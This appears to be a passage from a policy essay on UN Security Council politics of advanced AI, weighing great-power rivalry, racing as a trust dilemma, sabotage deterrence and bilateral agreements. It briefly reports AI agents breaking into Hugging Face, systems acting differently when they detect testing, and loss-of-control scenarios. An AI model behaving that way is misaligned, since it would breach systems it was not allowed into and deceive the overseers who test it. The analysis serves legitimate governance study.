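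The reasons for those objections are known mainly from Russian sources. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site CNews, says Western states particularly disliked the passages on sharing technology and on development aid. That is plausible, because other governments could use wording against monopolies to criticise American chip controls. But Western governments had accepted similarly awkward Chinese wording in 2024, so Russia's war in Ukraine and the choice of co-sponsors may have mattered as much as the text.

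Not all the opponents were hostile to the two bodies. The European Union had welcomed both in 2025. The text was chiefly about access and the UN's role, so the vote did not measure how seriously governments took the danger of losing control of AI.

### Who is divided from whom

The permanent members' answers differ least on whether AI is dangerous.

| | The danger | The remedy | The forum |
|---|---|---|---|
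| United States | Accepts a need for care, but no reason to pause | National expertise, shared good practice, an incident channel | Each government at home, and Beijing directly |
| China | AI must stay under human control | Stronger regulation, emergency response, cross-border cooperation | The UN, and Washington directly |
| Russia | Accepts risks, and speaks mainly of weapons | Human control in forms that each state chooses | Specialised UN bodies that work by consensus |
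| Britain and France | Losing control could be disastrous | International rules and common standards | The Council for debate, and for Britain the G20 for standards |

The governments' agreement that AI is dangerous is shallow, because each can have a different danger in mind. Still, none of the five permanent members told the Security Council that the danger was imaginary, whereas Trump had said that about climate change at the General Assembly a year earlier.

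The United States and its allies disagree about the remedy. Britain, France and China all want some form of stronger international regulation, though they have not shown that they want the same rules. London's stated position on this point is closer to Beijing's than to Washington's, so the dispute is not between the West and its rivals.

The United States and Russia both resist giving the Security Council authority over AI, but for different reasons. The United States objects to international regulation itself, so moving the subject to another UN body would not resolve its objection. Russia says it objects to a forum that Western states dominate, and it is willing to discuss AI where any country can block the outcome.

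States divide differently again over control of the technology. China and Russia demand wider access and condemn monopolies, and many developing countries agree with them, while the United States intends to keep its lead. The countries that own the best models and chips have the most to lose, much as large emitters did from moving climate policy into the Council. The November vote suggests how easily this dispute can dominate a text on another subject. A Council resolution confined to testing standards would first have to win over the United States, which opposes such standards, and Russia, which opposes using the Council. China might then ask for wording on access to chips in return for its vote.

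## Whether advanced AI could avoid the great-power split

Optimists think advanced AI could still become the common threat that climate change never became in the Security Council. Their argument has four premises:

1. If people lost control of an advanced AI system, every great power would suffer, including the one that built it.
2. Nobody would have intended the disaster, so governments could prepare for it without blaming a rival.
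3. Only a few states and companies can build such systems, so only a few would have to act.
4. Smaller accidents give visible warning before a catastrophe.

They conclude that the great powers could restrain their developers together while remaining rivals in everything else. Pessimists start from what a government would gain by going ahead alone:

1. Advanced AI promises military and economic advantage to whoever leads.
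2. Restraint means giving up some of that advantage, and no government can easily check that its rival has done the same.
3. Each government may therefore fear the other's lead more than it fears the technology.

They conclude that the competition will continue even if every government accepts that the technology is dangerous. All seven premises could be true at once, because everyone can want a technology even though it endangers them all.

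### What the evidence supports

The premise that everyone would suffer is strong if it concerns only what would happen after a loss of control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. Experts disagree about how likely such a loss is. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall gives similar disagreement as part of the explanation for the atomic bomb, since people at the time could not agree on whether the weapon threatened humanity's future or called for extraordinary measures.

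If an AI system escaped and caused a disaster, rival governments would probably blame its owner's government. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had shut down hospitals in Shanghai, Beijing would have known which country to accuse. An accident serious enough to convince governments of the danger might also make them less willing to cooperate, because there is more to blame a rival for after a disaster than before one.

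The premise that only a few states would have to act holds for now. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that only a state with leading laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build the first superintelligence, which means the United States with its allies, and perhaps China. But Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people build one on widely available hardware in the long run. They cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few can have had resources close to those of the largest companies.

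The incidents of 2026 support the premise that there would be visible warnings, but the warnings may not continue. Current systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A year without incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

On the pessimistic side, governments act on what they believe, even though nobody knows whether superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The political scientist James Fearon, however, argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect spies to eliminate any lead.

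The claim that a rival's restraint is hard to check is well supported. Inspectors can count aircraft and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. So two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who was ahead.

There is much better evidence that the United States fears a Chinese lead than that China fears an American one. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

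Public behaviour is limited evidence, as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed. But if this reading of China is right, the fear is not yet mutual, and American talk of a race could make China fearful too.

### Ebola, COVID-19, climate change and AI compared

| | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020 and 2021 | Climate change, 2021 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is threatened | Mainly three West African states | Everyone, including all the permanent members | Everyone, but poor and low-lying countries most | Everyone, if people lose control of a system |
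| Who can be blamed | No powerful state | China, which the United States accused of concealment | The largest emitters, past and present | The company whose system fails, and its government |
| What the measures cost the great powers | Money, staff and open borders | Little, apart from giving way over the WHO | Little at first, but perhaps pressure on emissions later | Little for incident reports, a great deal for limits on development |
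| Strategic advantage | Almost none | Some influence from exporting vaccines | Some, from cheap energy and new industries | Potentially very large |
| Forum | Security Council, General Assembly and WHO | Security Council and General Assembly | Security Council, with emissions left to the UN climate convention | Security Council for debate, General Assembly bodies, and a US–China channel |
| Result in the Council | A resolution naming a threat | Two resolutions with weaker wording, the first after a long delay | A Russian veto | No agreed text |

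Advanced AI shares features with COVID-19 and climate change that make them harder to securitise. As with COVID-19, a great power could be harmed and also be accused of causing the harm. As with climate change, the states that produce most of the danger would have to accept most of the restraint. Unlike either issue, AI also offers its leading producers the prospect of becoming more powerful than every other state.

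Four issues can't show which of these conditions matters most. If each of the five conditions is treated as either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and four issues can cover at most four of them. The issues are also not independent, because the same five governments hold the veto in every case and their diplomats reuse old wording.

With so few cases, general claims are easier to disprove than to prove. The great powers agreed on Ebola despite their hostility, so hostility does not always prevent agreement. Modest requests do not guarantee it, since the climate draft failed despite asking for little. Nor does a threat to everyone, since the only resolution to call an outbreak a threat to international peace concerned a regional epidemic.

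None of the three earlier issues shows how governments behave when the source of a danger can also make them much more powerful. The 1946 attempt to control atomic energy is closer to AI in that respect, but it faced too many other obstacles to show that strategic advantage alone causes such attempts to fail.

### Racing as a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions made by supporters of racing to build superintelligence: that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed actors that put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

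If the new system could overpower nuclear-armed states, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that strong would also be the most dangerous to lose control of, and it would probably have to improve too fast for control methods to keep up. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it power over their own country, perhaps enough for a coup, so a democracy that won the race could still lose its democratic government.

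Supporters of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate this with made-up values for each outcome. The table shows what one state gets. (The paper's own matrix matches the argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.)

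| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, so the state needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

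The result depends heavily on how much a government values winning alone. If that outcome is worth 9 instead of 2, the government needs to be more than 50 per cent confident. Above 10, racing is always better and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or tyranny. A president who discounts those dangers would set it much higher. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could move countries towards a moratorium, and any such model must assume something about how leaders value victory.

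Sears argued that a threat to humanity is necessarily a threat to every nation, so states that put national survival first should want to remove it. Katzke and Futerman also contest this reasoning, accepting the premise but not the conclusion. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. It will then build the system, even though it fully accepts the danger to humanity. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

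An agreement like that would need inspections. Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. According to Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, inspection works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and neither the economy nor the armed forces depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody's economy would depend on a system that did not yet exist.

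The weak point is the claim that inspectors could tell such a project apart from civilian AI. The companies that seem closest to superintelligence sell general-purpose models, so their next commercial model might be the forbidden one. An inspector could measure a data centre's size but would have to look much more closely to learn what it was running. Katzke and Futerman admit that the task would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed less computing power.

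### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect rivals to interfere with a bid for dominance, but they want to base stability on that threat. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would know that if it raced to build superintelligence, the others could sabotage the data centres and other facilities it depended on, so none would try. Schmidt had earlier chaired the commission that urged the United States to stay ahead of China in AI.

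This national framing could lead to restraint, as in the missile-defence treaty of 1972. Such deterrence would not need a Council vote, a treaty or a shared belief that humanity was in danger.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That motive is plausible, but a government can only act on it if it knows how close its rival is to such an advantage. If it guesses wrong, it may attack an ordinary data centre or wait until it is too late.

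### Loss of control, biological misuse and dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between the dangers from rival states, terrorists and loss of control. Governments may respond differently to each, even when the same AI model is the source of all three.

Dominance by one state is the hardest to treat as a common threat, because one government may want the outcome another fears. An agreement would have to stop the leader from using its lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a plan locking in one country's lead in AI would look as unfair to its rivals as the Baruch Plan did to Moscow.

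Biological misuse by a terrorist group is a much more promising subject for agreement between the great powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that governments could all want to keep their monopoly on force as AI strengthens groups outside their control. The precedent is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, through which the superpowers tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while keeping their own. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in preventing further spread.

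States can also take many of the necessary measures domestically. A government that makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, gains some safety even if no other country does the same, and no foreign inspector has to enter a laboratory. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such national measures could be a first step towards international agreement, as they were before the ban on biological weapons.

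Open models are the main obstacle to a strict agreement on biological misuse. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Such an agreement might therefore require governments to stop companies from publishing some models. China and many developing countries, which want wider access to AI, would probably see that rule as another way to protect the American lead.

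Loss of control falls between these two cases. Governments could exchange safety methods without limiting anyone's ambitions. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The example may not carry over to AI. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technologies took close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Another study in the review, by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, found that investment in safety can increase overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

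Limiting how powerful an AI system may become is different, because the computing power that a treaty would cap also gives a country its lead in AI. An agreement to prevent loss of control would therefore also determine which country could dominate, so it would need the level of trust that Katzke and Futerman hope for.

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives a more general reason to think that narrow agreements could survive a wider rivalry. Max distinguishes commercial systems ("low-AGI") from systems that states build for intelligence, war and survival ("high-AGI"). Max expects attempts at securitisation to meet more resistance in the commercial sphere, where engineers and regulators work with the systems daily and can check alarming claims against their experience. Few people have such experience of secret state programmes, so claims about a rival's intentions are harder to dispute there.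 Max therefore predicts that cooperation on commercial standards will continue indefinitely alongside an arms race in state systems.

The events of 2026 do not fit this division well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a commercial laboratory, and the heads of two such laboratories, who know the systems as well as anyone, gave the Security Council some of its strongest warnings. Max's main historical parallel, taken from Tom Casier's 2020 study of relations between the European Union and Russia, has also become less convincing. In that study, trade and energy links survived years of strategic crisis. Max treats this as a stable equilibrium, but Europe gave up most of its Russian gas after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

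Cold War history gives some support to the idea that rivals could cooperate on advanced AI, since the rivals of that period kept several narrow agreements through long periods of hostility. Measures that don't affect which country leads in AI, such as DNA screening and incident warnings, have the best chance of lasting. They would make some disasters less likely, but would not stop a company or government from building a system it could not control.

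### Whether governments need securitisation at all

Security language can weaken controls as well as strengthen them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025 the US Congress considered, but did not pass, a ten-year ban on states regulating AI. Supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it.

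The Copenhagen School mostly worried that governments would use threats to claim more power over people, but here officials and companies use the threat to argue that the government should exercise less power over an industry.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice would fail even as security policy. Its supporters promise a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. They promise faster innovation, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. They also promise greater security, but would remove the checks that keep dangerous biological knowledge from spreading. The narrowing gap is the most striking evidence but not the most durable, because a lead that shrinks in a year can grow again. A supporter of racing could also cite a closer rival as a reason to hurry.

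Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather treat AI as a risk to manage. They build on "riskification", an idea Olaf Corry developed for climate change. In riskification, a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions, such as safety margins and long-term planning, rather than exceptional measures against a threat.

Much of what companies and governments have proposed for AI fits this description. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and regulators have long expected similar reporting from drug makers and airlines. A government could accept such rules without agreeing that humanity's survival is at stake. This would suit the permanent members, which agree more that the danger exists than on how large it is.

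Riskification also has drawbacks. If officials present insecurity as a permanent condition, people may come to accept both the danger and the surveillance used to manage it. Routine policy may also be too weak. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first. They also concede that it will be hard to reconcile the urgency of the problem with rules meant to last.

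The more serious objection is that routine policy is slow. Even the Montreal Protocol, one of its successes, came thirteen years after the first warning about the ozone layer. The head of Anthropic told the Council in 2026 that extremely powerful AI might be a year or two away. If he is right, a process as slow as the ozone talks would finish long after the important decisions had been made. But emergency powers adopted because of his forecast would remain in force after the reason for them had gone if he turned out to be wrong.

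Florian Rabitz, a political scientist in Vilnius, argues that strong international agreements on new technologies are out of reach at first, because states are uncertain about the effects and differ greatly in their capabilities. These obstacles shrink with time, but states that wait for better evidence may find the technology as entrenched as nuclear weapons became.

The ozone treaty suggests a partial solution, because its members could tighten the limits by majority vote as the science improved. Governments could begin with reports and tests for AI, and agree beforehand which results would trigger stricter measures. That decision would still be hard, but they could make it before anyone knew whose system had failed.

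### Agreement outside the Council

A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would avoid the veto, so Russia could not block it, and neither government would have to accept a global structure. Fewer governments would have to accept that there is a threat, though each leader would still have to persuade people at home. The incident channel announced in September 2026 is a small beginning. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as another early step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a far more ambitious aim, which two governments could not achieve for long if others remained free to build superintelligence.

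A bilateral agreement binds only the states that sign it, whereas the Security Council can oblige every UN member to act. If Washington and Beijing limited the size of AI training runs, a company might move its work to a country without such limits. The two governments could use their control of chips and markets to press that country to adopt the limits, but the country would have had no say in setting them. Governments that already complain of digital hegemony and exclusive clubs would then have a stronger case.

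A bilateral agreement would also have no outside body to settle accusations of cheating unless the two governments created one. The agreement would last only as long as both governments wanted it. The United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when it no longer considered the limits useful.

Governments can negotiate outside the Council and then bring it the result. In 2015 the five permanent members and Germany agreed with Iran on limits to its nuclear programme, and the Council endorsed the deal unanimously within a week. Washington and Beijing could do the same with an AI agreement if they wanted its terms to bind other countries. Britain, France and Russia could each still veto it, but doing so would mean opposing both leading AI powers. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018 despite the Council's endorsement.
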